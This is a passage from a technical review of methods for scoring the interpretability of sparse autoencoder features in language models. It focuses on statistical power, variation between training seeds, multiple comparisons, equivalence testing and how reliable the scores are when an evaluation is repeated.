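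More importantly, the check covered only RouteSAE features. GPT-4o's scores might match human ratings for these features but be too low for features from the ordinary SAE, which would exaggerate RouteSAE's lead. A check on a judge that compares two methods needs to include features from both, as Jin and colleagues' study did.

Human agreement also wouldn't explain why RouteSAE scored higher. When Shi and colleagues replaced the trained router with one that weighted all layers equally, the features were still rated higher than those from the ordinary TopK SAE, so much of the advantage may come from using several layers. The ordinary SAE used only layer 11, about three quarters of the way through the model, while RouteSAE could also use earlier layers. In Pythia-70M, SAE features from earlier layers were easier to explain.

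### Intruder tests

Ratings and prediction tests both require someone to describe a feature in words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability without Explanations*, adapted tests that avoid this step. In an intruder test, the judge has to pick out the one passage that doesn't activate a feature from among several that do. With four active passages and one intruder, guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

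With this test, a good feature no longer loses points for a bad explanation. A judge may recognise that four passages have a similar tone or grammatical structure without being able to describe it in a sentence. The test also has right answers, and people and language models can take it in the same form.

The result still depends on which passages the experimenter chooses. If the four active passages are about football and the intruder is about cooking, a judge can find the intruder by topic, even if the feature responds only to the word "goalkeeper". An intruder about football that doesn't contain that word would make the test harder. If a feature has two unrelated meanings and the active passages include both, the intruder will be hard to find, which correctly lowers the feature's score. But, as with top-and-random scoring, a test that uses only the strongest activations may miss one of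 the meanings.

### What people and language models both miss

The same problem affects human ratings. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often suggested a single, simple concept, but its top sentences from another dataset could suggest a different one. The illusion also appeared for directions that combined many neurons, so it is a concern for SAE features too. The researchers attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

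Seeing only the passages that activate a feature most strongly could mislead a careful rater. For example, a feature might be active on 1,000 passages, of which 50 are about chess and the rest have nothing obvious in common. If chess produces the strongest activations, the top 20 passages may all be about chess. A rater who sees only those would confidently call the feature interpretable, although the chess explanation covers only 5% of the passages that activate it.

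A language model that saw the same 20 passages would probably give the same answer. Agreement between people and language models therefore can't rule out the illusion when both see the same selection of passages. Jin and colleagues' annotators saw the same passages as GPT-5-mini, and Shi and colleagues' annotators saw the same ones as GPT-4o. Both studies test whether the language model interprets the passages as a person would, but not whether the passages represent the feature fairly.

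Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this illusion by drawing passages from the whole range of a feature's activations and rating each part of the range separately. Raters in the Gated SAE study could also see passages with weaker activations, though their instructions emphasised the strongest. Adding passages from a second dataset would test for the illusion more directly, because an explanation that fits only the first dataset would fail on the second.

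Human raters contribute some things that a standard automated score lacks. They can say that a feature has no explanation, whereas in the usual procedure the explainer must always give one. They can also use other kinds of evidence. For example, the display in the Gated SAE study listed the tokens that each feature made the model more or less likely to predict, which would help a rater recognise a feature like the closing-parenthesis one in Pythia-70M. People may also write better explanations, as Bills and colleagues' contractors did, although language models have improved greatly since then.

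## How much a slight difference in mean score can show

Suppose one method's features score 0.31 on average and another's score 0.28. The methods may really differ, or the researchers may have happened to pick better features from the first method's dictionary. We need the number of features and the spread of their scores to work out how large a gap chance can produce. For Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues printed five scores for the first features of a layer 1 dictionary, which give a rough idea of the spread.

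### The margin of error

The five scores are 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and their mean is 0.306. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, subtract the mean from each score, square the results and add them up, which gives 0.316. Then divide by one less than the number of scores and take the square root:

s = √(0.316 / 4) = 0.281

Five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the dictionary's true standard deviation runs from 0.17 to 0.81. But 0.28 is plausible, because van der Ben and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.42 in much larger samples of simulation scores from Pythia-160M, across four sources of text.

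The average of a random sample varies less than the individual scores do. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's average and the true average, is s/√n for n features. A comparison involves two averages, each with its own error, so the standard error of the difference is larger:

SE = s√(2/n)

With 150 features per method, as in the main Pythia-70M comparison, the standard error of the difference is 0.281 × √(2/150), or 0.032. About 95% of samples give a difference within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the margin is ±0.064. The gap of 0.03 in the opening example is therefore compatible with anything from a true deficit of 0.03 to a true lead of 0.09.

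### How many features a comparison needs

The margin describes a result after the fact. Before running a study, researchers need to know how likely it is to find a difference of a given size, which is called its power. To be significant at the usual 5% level, an observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly that large, half of all studies will fall short by chance. For 80% of studies to succeed, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting the difference d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of features needed per method:

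n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

| Features per method | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.063 | ±0.123 | 0.18 |
| 150 | 0.032 | ±0.064 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.018 | ±0.035 | 0.05 |
| 3,100 | 0.007 | ±0.014 | 0.02 |

The number of features needed to detect a difference in mean score is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many features. The smallest samples in Cunningham and colleagues' first round had 40 features, enough to detect only very large differences.

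A study that is too small also exaggerates the differences it does find. If the true difference is 0.05, a comparison with 150 features per method has about a 34% chance of a significant result. A significant result in the right direction must be at least 0.064, and such results would average about 0.085. A reader who sees only these would overestimate the method's advantage by about 70%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a power calculator because Card and colleagues found in 2020 that standard language-processing test sets were too small for many of the effects that papers reported as significant.

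The required sample size depends on the scoring method as well as the size of the difference. Detection scores in van der Ben and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 0.086 on text from the Pile. At that spread, about 290 features per method would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02. But two methods may also differ by less in detection score than in simulation score, so the smaller sample doesn't make detection a ten times better test.

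*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula for tests in which language models answer questions. It separates the variation between questions from the randomness in each answer. Similarly, feature scores vary partly because of stable differences between features and partly because of chance in the choice of passages. Scoring each feature several times reduces only the variation due to the choice of passages.

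For example, suppose luck accounts for half of the variance. Compared with scoring 150 features once each, scoring them four times each would reduce the variance of their average by 37.5%. Scoring 600 different features once each would take the same number of scorings and reduce the variance by 75%. For comparing averages with a fixed number of scorings, it is therefore better to score new features than to rescore the same ones, as long as the dictionary has enough of them.

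### Why more features from one dictionary are not enough

The Pythia-70M dictionaries in the main comparison had only 1,024 features, and PCA and ICA can produce at most 512 directions there, so researchers couldn't sample 3,100 features from any of them. They could instead score every feature, which would eliminate sampling error. If one dictionary's average were then 0.02 higher than another's, the difference between those two dictionaries would be real, apart from noise in the scoring itself.

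A slight difference in mean score between two dictionaries isn't enough to conclude that the methods used to train them differ. All the features in a dictionary come from one training run, and another run with a different seed would produce a different dictionary with a somewhat different mean. A trial of two teaching methods with one classroom each has the same weakness, however many pupils take the test. To support a claim about the methods, researchers need to train several dictionaries with each.

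The variance of the difference then has two parts. If each method has k seeds and the researchers score n features per seed, it is:

Var = 2(σ²_seed / k + σ²_feature / (kn))

σ_feature is the spread of scores within a dictionary, for which the estimate above is 0.281. σ_seed is the spread of the dictionaries' true averages around the method's long-run average. Increasing n reduces only the second term, so with one seed the standard error can never fall below √2 × σ_seed.

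σ_seed isn't known for simulation scores on Pythia-70M, but 0.02 is a reasonable assumption for illustration. The intervals in Jin and colleagues' five-seed test of C²R imply a spread of roughly 0.01 between dictionaries, though that test measured the accuracy of a judge's predictions, which is on a different scale. If σ_seed is 0.02 and each method has one seed, the standard error is 0.043 with 150 features, a third larger than the simple calculation gives. Adding features can't reduce it below 0.028, so the minimum detectable difference can't fall below 0.08.

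The table shows what happens when researchers score 750 features per method but divide them among different numbers of seeds.

| Seeds per method | Features per seed | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 0.032 | Impossible to estimate |
| 3 | 250 | 0.022 | ±0.061 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.019 | ±0.044 |
| 10 | 75 | 0.017 | ±0.036 |

The margins in the last column are more than 1.96 standard errors because researchers would have to estimate the spread between seeds from a few runs, which makes the estimate uncertain. With three seeds per method, the margin is 2.78 standard errors.

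Some baselines don't depend on a random seed. The neuron basis comes with the model, and PCA finds the same directions every time on the same data. When an SAE is compared with one of these, the seed term applies only to the SAE, and the standard error with one seed is at least 0.020. ICA starts from a random point, so comparing an SAE with ICA requires repeated runs of both.

#### Related observations

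Miller describes the general problem as clustering. Some reading tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Treating those questions as independent makes the average look more precise than it is. To correct for this, Miller adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

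Here n is the total number of scores, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different scores in the same group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's tests with Anthropic's models, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on the reading test DROP, 1.88 times on a set of arithmetic problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H.

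Features are grouped by dictionary, and a very weak correlation within groups can matter because the groups are large. With the values above, σ²_seed is 0.5% of the total variance, so the correlation between the scores of two features from the same dictionary is 0.005. Grouping multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1) × 0.005, which is about 1.75 when n is 150.

Miller's correction doesn't help a study with one dictionary per method, because one training run contains no information about how much training runs differ. If all the scores belong to a single group, the added term cancels the ordinary variance and the formula gives a meaningless standard error of almost exactly zero.

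Treating answers about the same feature as independent can make the standard error too small. Suppose researchers test 150 features on 100 passages each and find an average accuracy of 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between features. Treating the 15,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.35 points. Treating each feature as one observation gives 0.82 points, which is the right figure for an average over features.

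Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. Correct margins would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

#### Seeds in current practice

Interpretability researchers have begun to treat their results as estimates with uncertainty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which studies methods for finding circuits, warns that relying on unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, a clear improvement on reporting one run.

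Readers can easily mistake the standard deviation of three results for a margin of error. A 95% margin for the average of three runs is about 2.5 standard deviations, so error bars of one standard deviation make the average look much more certain than it is. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reproduces a conference checklist on which authors are asked to state which of the two their error bars show and which source of variation the bars capture.

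Naihin and Stambler trained three seeds per design for their classification tests of cosine-scored SAEs. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.3 points for the standard SAE and 1.3 points for the version with a separate exponent for each feature. Their average accuracies differed by 14.6 points, or about 19 standard errors, so three seeds are plenty for a difference that large. The share of interpretable features differed by less than one point, and they give no spread across seeds for it, although a difference that small needs repeated runs more than a large one does.

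*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends running a method under K seeds and averaging how closely the resulting features match over all pairs of runs:

stability = (1 / (K(K − 1))) Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ)

Fᵢ is the set of features from seed i. Align could be the average similarity after pairing each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other. This measures whether the same features recur across seeds, not whether the average score stays the same. Two dictionaries could have the same average score with no features in common, or share most of their features and have different averages because the remaining features score differently.

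### Many baselines and many layers

The main Pythia-70M comparison sets SAE features against four baselines at each of six layers, which makes 24 comparisons. If none of the methods truly differed and the tests were independent, each would still have a 5% chance of a significant result. The chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

All four comparisons at a layer use the same 150 SAE features, so the tests are not independent. This lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but false positives tend to occur together. A lucky sample of SAE features at one layer could appear to beat all four baselines, and readers might mistake this for four separate confirmations.

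Holm's procedure controls the chance of any false positive and works even when tests share data. It compares the smallest of the 24 p-values with 0.05/24, the next smallest with 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results declared significant. *evalci* can apply either procedure to all pairwise comparisons, so that users don't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

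Correcting for multiple comparisons makes slight differences harder to establish. The smallest p-value has to be below about 0.002, which requires a difference of at least 3.08 standard errors. With 150 features per method, the minimum detectable difference rises from 0.09 to about 0.13. A lead of 0.2 in an early layer would probably be significant after correction, but a lead of 0.03 in layer 4 or 5 would not.

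Researchers can avoid much of this problem by planning fewer tests. If the question is whether SAE features score higher than ICA features on average over all six layers, one test is enough. It pools 900 features per method, and the minimum detectable difference is about 0.04, ignoring variation between seeds. However, researchers can't tell from this test at which layers the difference occurs.

When a study compares several systems on the same items, one overall test can first check whether any of them differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that, with only two systems, this test is equivalent to the usual paired test. It also describes a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between groups. For feature scores, each dictionary could be a group. Such a model usually assumes that the spread between groups is the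 same for every method, which would be hard to check with three seeds per method. In Naihin and Stambler's test, the standard deviation across seeds was more than four times as large for one design as for the other, but with so few runs even that difference could be due to chance.

Unplanned comparisons are riskier because we can't count how many patterns the researchers would have noticed. In a pilot with 200 features per design, Naihin and Stambler saw a hint that their new SAE did better than the standard one on rarely active features. With 1,000 features per design, the two SAEs were within two points of each other on those features, and Naihin and Stambler attributed the earlier pattern to noise. If half of the pilot's features were rarely active and about 20% of those were interpretable, the margin of error for the difference on those features would have been ±11 points.

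### Overlapping intervals and skewed scores

Many papers plot each method's average with its own 95% interval, and readers often check whether the intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. With 150 features, each average has a margin of ±0.045, so averages of 0.30 and 0.38 have overlapping intervals of 0.255 to 0.345 and 0.335 to 0.425. But the difference of 0.08 has a margin of ±0.064, so its interval is 0.016 to 0.144, which excludes zero, and its p-value is about 0.014. Readers need the interval for the difference, which authors can easily report.

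All of these calculations rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values closely follows a bell curve even when the values themselves don't. Interpretation scores are often far from a bell curve. In a weak dictionary, most may be near zero and a few high, while in a strong dictionary, many may be close to the maximum. The bell curve is usually an adequate approximation for the average of 150 features, but it can be badly wrong for small samples or for scores near the minimum or maximum.

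*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that methods based on the central limit theorem usually understate the uncertainty by a wide margin when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a scorer classifies all 20 passages for a feature correctly, the usual standard error for a proportion p, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. An exact calculation gives a lower limit of 83%.

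A permutation test avoids assuming a bell curve. To compare 150 scores from each of two dictionaries, researchers can:

1. Calculate the difference between the two averages.
2. Put all 300 scores together and deal them at random into two groups of 150.
3. Calculate the difference between the averages of the random groups.
4. Repeat the dealing thousands of times.

The p-value is the share of random reassignments of the method labels that give a difference in mean score at least as large as the real one, in either direction. If the labels don't matter, the real difference should look like a typical random one.

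This version treats features as the independent units, so it tests whether two particular dictionaries differ. To support a claim about methods, researchers have to shuffle whole dictionaries, and the number of seeds then limits how small the p-value can be. With three seeds per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six dictionaries into two groups of three. Even if every dictionary from one method scores higher than every dictionary from the other, two of the 20 divisions are that extreme, so p is 0.10. The lowest possible p-value is 0.03 with four seeds and 0.008 with five. A test with three seeds can reach significance only by assuming something about the shape of the distribution.

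### Pairing

When two models answer the same questions, researchers can gain precision by analysing the difference on each question. Hard questions lower both models' scores, and this shared effect disappears from the difference. Miller's formula is:

SE_paired = √(SE²_A + SE²_B − 2r SE_A SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If r is 0.5 and the models have equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third in the same situation, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

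Features don't come in pairs the way questions do. Feature 12 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 12 in another, so van der Ben and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores. Researchers can look for matching features, but the matches may cover only a small part of each dictionary. Naihin and Stambler found counterparts in the cosine dictionary for 8,661 of the standard SAE's 64,450 live features, or about 13%, when they required similar activations and similar directions. Comparing only these features would be precise, but it would leave out most of what distinguishes the dictionaries.

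Passages are easier to share. Both methods can be scored on examples from the same pool of text, with the same random passages as negatives. If some pools happen to be easier, both methods benefit. The following made-up averages are for two dictionaries on three pools:

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Dictionary B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
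| Difference | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If each dictionary had used its own three pools of passages, the standard error of the difference would be 0.070, and a lead of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. With shared pools, the standard error is 0.006. How much this pairing helps in practice depends on how much scores vary from one draw of passages to another. Pairing removes only the variation that the two methods share, so chance variation from the choice of features and training seed remains.

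### When no difference is not equality

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal. Suppose a new method's mean score is 0.01 higher than an old one's, with 150 features scored for each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.054 to 0.074, so the new method could be clearly worse or clearly better than the old one.

An equivalence test assumes that two methods differ by an important amount unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference in mean score that they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the true difference is above minus the margin and whether it is below plus the margin. Each test allows a 5% error rate, and the methods count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely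 between those two limits.

With a margin of ±0.05, the example above does not show equivalence, because its 90% interval runs from −0.043 to 0.063 and so extends past 0.05. With 600 features per method and the same observed difference, the interval would be −0.017 to 0.037, which would show that the two dictionaries are equivalent within that margin.

In Naihin and Stambler's comparison, 20.1% of the standard SAE's features counted as interpretable, compared with 19.2% for the cosine version. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.8 to 2.0 points.

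| Margin chosen | Larger of the two p-values | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 0.011 | Equivalent |
| ±3 points | 0.12 | Not established |

The conclusion depends on the equivalence margin, which Naihin and Stambler did not set. A margin of five points is generous, since the standard SAE would lose a quarter of its interpretable features if its score fell by that much. With a margin of two points, or a tenth of those features, a study would need about 6,900 features per design to have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal designs are equivalent.

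Variation between seeds could also overturn the result. If the interpretable share typically varied by two points between training runs, the 90% interval would widen to between −6.4 and 4.6 points, which extends beyond even the five-point margin.

A new design is often meant to improve something other than interpretability, so only a drop in the mean score would matter. Researchers can then test just the lower limit of the difference. The Gated SAE ratings are most useful when read this way. Van der Ben and colleagues found small differences between SAE designs. They write that this doesn't prove the designs are the same, only that their samples were too small to detect a difference in the distributions.

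### Differences large enough to matter

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. A comparison of two dictionaries with 100,000 features each could detect a difference of 0.0035 in their average simulation scores, but the p-value would not show whether that difference is large enough to justify choosing one dictionary over the other.

One way to judge the size of a difference is to ask how often a random feature from the better dictionary would outscore a random feature from the other. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.281, the answers are:

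| Difference in average score | Chance that the better dictionary's feature scores higher |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 55% |
| 0.09 | 59% |

Someone reading features one at a time would probably not notice a difference of 0.02. Lee and colleagues got a larger gain, 0.029 on GPT-2 XL neurons, by rewriting the explainer's prompt. If a new prompt can move the average more than a new SAE design does, the design's advantage may have little practical value even if it is real.

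Standard labels such as a "small" or "medium" effect don't show whether a difference matters, because they are based on the spread of the scores rather than on how the features will be used. A small average gain could matter if it came from rare features that were important for safety. Even a large gain could be worthless if the features played no part in the task. Deciding how large a difference must be to matter therefore requires some idea of what the features are for.

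### Steps of a sound comparison

1. Decide whether the claim is about two particular dictionaries or about the methods that produced them. A claim about methods needs several seeds per method, and at least four if the researchers plan to use a permutation test.
2. Choose one main score, the layers to test, and the smallest difference that would matter. Write these down before looking at any results.
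3. Train several dictionaries with the same method and compare them with one another as if they were rivals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test of this kind on two samples from one model. Also include a positive control, which is a case where a difference is expected. For features, random directions could serve as a baseline that a good dictionary should beat easily.
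4. Use the spread between those dictionaries to choose the numbers of seeds and features. If σ_seed is 0.02 and σ_feature is 0.281, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes roughly ten seeds with 80 features each, or five seeds with 370 features each. Ten seeds are affordable on a model as small as Pythia-70M.
5. Give both methods the same number of active features per token, dictionary size, passages, explainer and scorer. Draw the features at random from those that are alive, and report how many are dead. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists language-model judges among the sources of uncertainty in evaluations, so repeat some of the scoring to see how much the answers change.
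6. Calculate one average per dictionary, then compare the two sets of averages. Report the difference with its interval, and correct for every comparison made.
7. Call the methods different if the corrected test finds a difference, and equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin. Both can be true of a difference that is real but too small to matter. If neither is true, call the result inconclusive.
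8. Publish the score of every feature, so that others can calculate the spread and plan their own studies. Van der Ben and colleagues' reporting checklist also asks for the source of the text, how the researchers selected examples, the number of draws, the explainer's version and a measure of stability. It doesn't ask for the scorer or the number of training seeds, and a comparison of methods should include both.

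## How far scores change when the evaluation is repeated

A feature's score can change when the evaluation is repeated, because the new run may use different passages or a different explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues measured these changes on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. When the passages changed, the rankings of individual features were often close to random. Average scores can be much more stable, provided every dictionary goes through the same procedure.

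For most of their experiments, they used one BatchTopK SAE per model, with an average of 160 active features per token. The SAE for Pythia-160M had 16,384 features and the one for Apertus-8B had 65,536. Gemini Flash did all the scoring and, unless stated otherwise, wrote the explanations. Each experiment covered about 250 features and changed one thing:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, the web-text collection C4, Wikipedia, or code from GitHub, with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each
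- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activate a feature most
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- **Paraphrase:** the original explanation or one of three rewordings, all scored on the same passages

Another experiment compared three SAE designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard) with the rest of the procedure fixed. All the experiments used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores.

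### Measuring agreement between runs

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

σ²_between is the variance between features' long-run average scores, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score across repeated runs. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score and 0 if features have no stable differences at all. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

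The ICC can be low for two very different reasons, as these made-up scores show:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second run, with separate noise for each feature | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second run, with a shift shared by all features | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When the evaluation is repeated, noise that is independent for each feature changes the ranking but largely cancels out in the average. Scoring more features doesn't remove a shift shared by all of them, which changes the average but not the ranking.

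Top-k overlap measures how much two runs agree on the k highest-scoring features. It is the number of features on both top-k lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If two top-ten lists share seven features, they contain 13 different features in all, so the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. Two lists of k features drawn at random from N would have an overlap of about k/(2N − k). Van der Ben and colleagues divide the observed overlap by this value to get the lift, so a lift of 1 means the lists agree no more than expected by chance.

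### Agreement on Pythia-160M

| What changed | Simulation ICC | Detection ICC | Fuzzing ICC | Purity ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the scores depended on the explanation's meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have exaggerated the agreement. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, the ICCs were 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

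No score had even moderate reliability when the corpus or draw changed. For simulation, the top-ten lists from different draws had a lift of 0.8, which is slightly less overlap than two random lists would have. Choosing the ten best features to study from a single draw is therefore mostly random. Across paraphrases, the lift was 28, or about seven shared features out of ten.

A high ICC doesn't guarantee that the top of the ranking is stable. When the explainer changed, detection had an ICC of 0.75, but its lift of 2.6 corresponds to only one feature shared between the two top-ten lists. The coarse scale is probably part of the reason. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages with yes-or-no answers, so scores could change only in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation between features was also about 0.05, so many features must have had the same score, and small changes could easily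 decide which ones reached the top ten.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable across all conditions, but their average fuzzing score on Pythia-160M was between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance (0.5). The ICC is bound to be low when a test hardly distinguishes one feature from another. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose got fuzzing scores of about 75% for SAEs on the same model, using more passages and a different explainer and scorer. Fuzzing may be more reliable in that setting, but confirming this would take a new test.

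### Draws that shift every feature

Much of the variation behind the low ICC for simulation across draws is a shift shared across features rather than separate noise in each feature's score. The table gives the average simulation score for each draw and the scores of Pythia-160M feature 2208, the paper's example of instability.

| Draw | Feature 2208 | Pythia-160M average | Apertus-8B average |
|---|---|---|---|
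| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Across five draws, the average score over 239 Pythia-160M features ranges from −0.12 to 0.52. If random variation were independent across features, this average would typically change by about 0.02 between draws. Each draw's average is similar on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and the draws rank in the same order on both models. Purity scores show the same pattern, with averages from 0.30 to 0.62 on Pythia-160M and the same ranking of draws on Apertus-8B.

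Feature 2208's score mostly follows the shift in the average score between draws. Four of its five scores are within 0.09 of the average for the draw, and only the second is much higher. The explanations can't account for the change in its score, because Gemini Flash wrote nearly identical ones in all five draws, each about algebraic equations.

The ICC estimates a share of variance, which cannot be negative, but the shared shift can make the estimate negative. The shift adds to the variation within each feature but moves all the features' averages equally, so the usual formula subtracts too much within-feature variation. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the shift accounts for about 44% of the variance in these scores. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the ICC of −0.02 as "less consistent than chance". Removing the shift would raise it to about 0.12, which is still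 poor but no longer below chance.

The paper doesn't explain the shift. The software may have picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages, so that each draw had a similar mix of stronger and weaker passages, in a similar order, for every feature. The scorer's prompt may also have contributed. The paper describes simulation as predicting activations token by token, but in the prompt it prints, the scorer is told to give one number per text. A correlation across ten texts has a standard deviation of about 0.33 even if the predictions are unrelated to the activations, and the scores within each draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35. A simulation test with hundreds of token-level predictions might be considerably more stable.

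### Small shares of variance and real differences

The paper's main claim is that choices in the evaluation procedure account for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's design does. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7% according to the text, but the detailed results give 50% and 2%. The claim holds with either pair.

In the detailed results, the shares for corpus, draw, explainer, paraphrase and design add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for stable differences between features. The percentages therefore seem to show how the variation from these five sources divides up, not each source's share of all the variation in scores. They also depend on which alternatives the researchers chose. For example, comparing the Pile with GitHub code will probably produce a larger corpus effect than comparing it with another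 collection of web pages.

A design can account for a small share of the variance and still have a clearly different average score. The largest gap on Pythia-160M was in simulation, where the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.602 and the standard SAE 0.756. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the scores within each group gives Cohen's d, which is −0.44 here. For two groups of equal size, the corresponding share of variance is:

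d² / (d² + 4) = 0.046

The design therefore accounts for about 4.6% of the variance in that comparison. By the usual power calculation, a study would need only about 81 features per design for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. With about 250 per design, the observed gap is roughly five standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of features.

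The share of variance is still useful to someone interested in single features, because it shows how little a feature's SAE design tells them about its score. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.44 would mean that a random feature from the standard SAE outscores a random Matryoshka feature about 62% of the time.

The result also doesn't establish that standard SAEs are more interpretable than Matryoshka SAEs. The gap was almost zero on fuzzing and only 0.10 standard deviations on purity. Each design had only one trained dictionary. The standard SAE controlled sparsity with a penalty while the other two used k = 160, so the dictionaries may also have differed in how many features were active at once.

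### Which comparisons survive

Independent noise in each feature's score affects an average much less than a ranking. Detection scores had an ICC of 0.18 across five draws, meaning that more than 80% of their variance did not persist from one draw to the next, but their average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629. The usual margin of error for an average already includes this noise because it is calculated from the observed spread of the scores.

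A shared shift is a more serious problem because the margin of error from a single run doesn't include it. Its effect on a comparison depends on whether it changes both sets of scores by the same amount. Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B differed by at most 0.07 in average simulation score when scored on the same numbered draw, but using draw 3 for Pythia-160M and draw 5 for Apertus-8B would have produced a gap of 0.65. Two SAEs scored in the same way on the same model would probably share most of a shift too, though one design could be more sensitive to it.

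Comparisons between papers are less reliable because the papers may score their SAEs on different text. Average simulation scores for the same Pythia-160M SAE ranged from 0.567 on GitHub code to 0.705 on the Pile. That difference of 0.138 is almost as large as the biggest gap between designs. If one paper used code and another used the Pile, readers could easily mistake the effect of the text for an effect of the design. Changing the explainer had a much smaller effect, with an average of 0.740 for Gemini Flash and 0.753 for GPT-4o-mini, but these were the only two models compared and they have similar capability.

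Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that average scores changed little when the same procedure was repeated. He ran SAEBench's automated interpretation test five times on the same Gemma 2 2B dictionary, drawing 1,000 features at random each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. When he kept the same 1,000 features, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, so most of the variation in the first set of runs came from the choice of features. Three other dictionaries, including ones for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B, gave similarly stable averages.

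Chanin calculates that two dictionaries scored once each should differ by at least 0.016 before anyone treats the difference as real. This threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation, a multiple that allows for having only five runs. It applies only to differences between two particular dictionaries and doesn't include variation from training.

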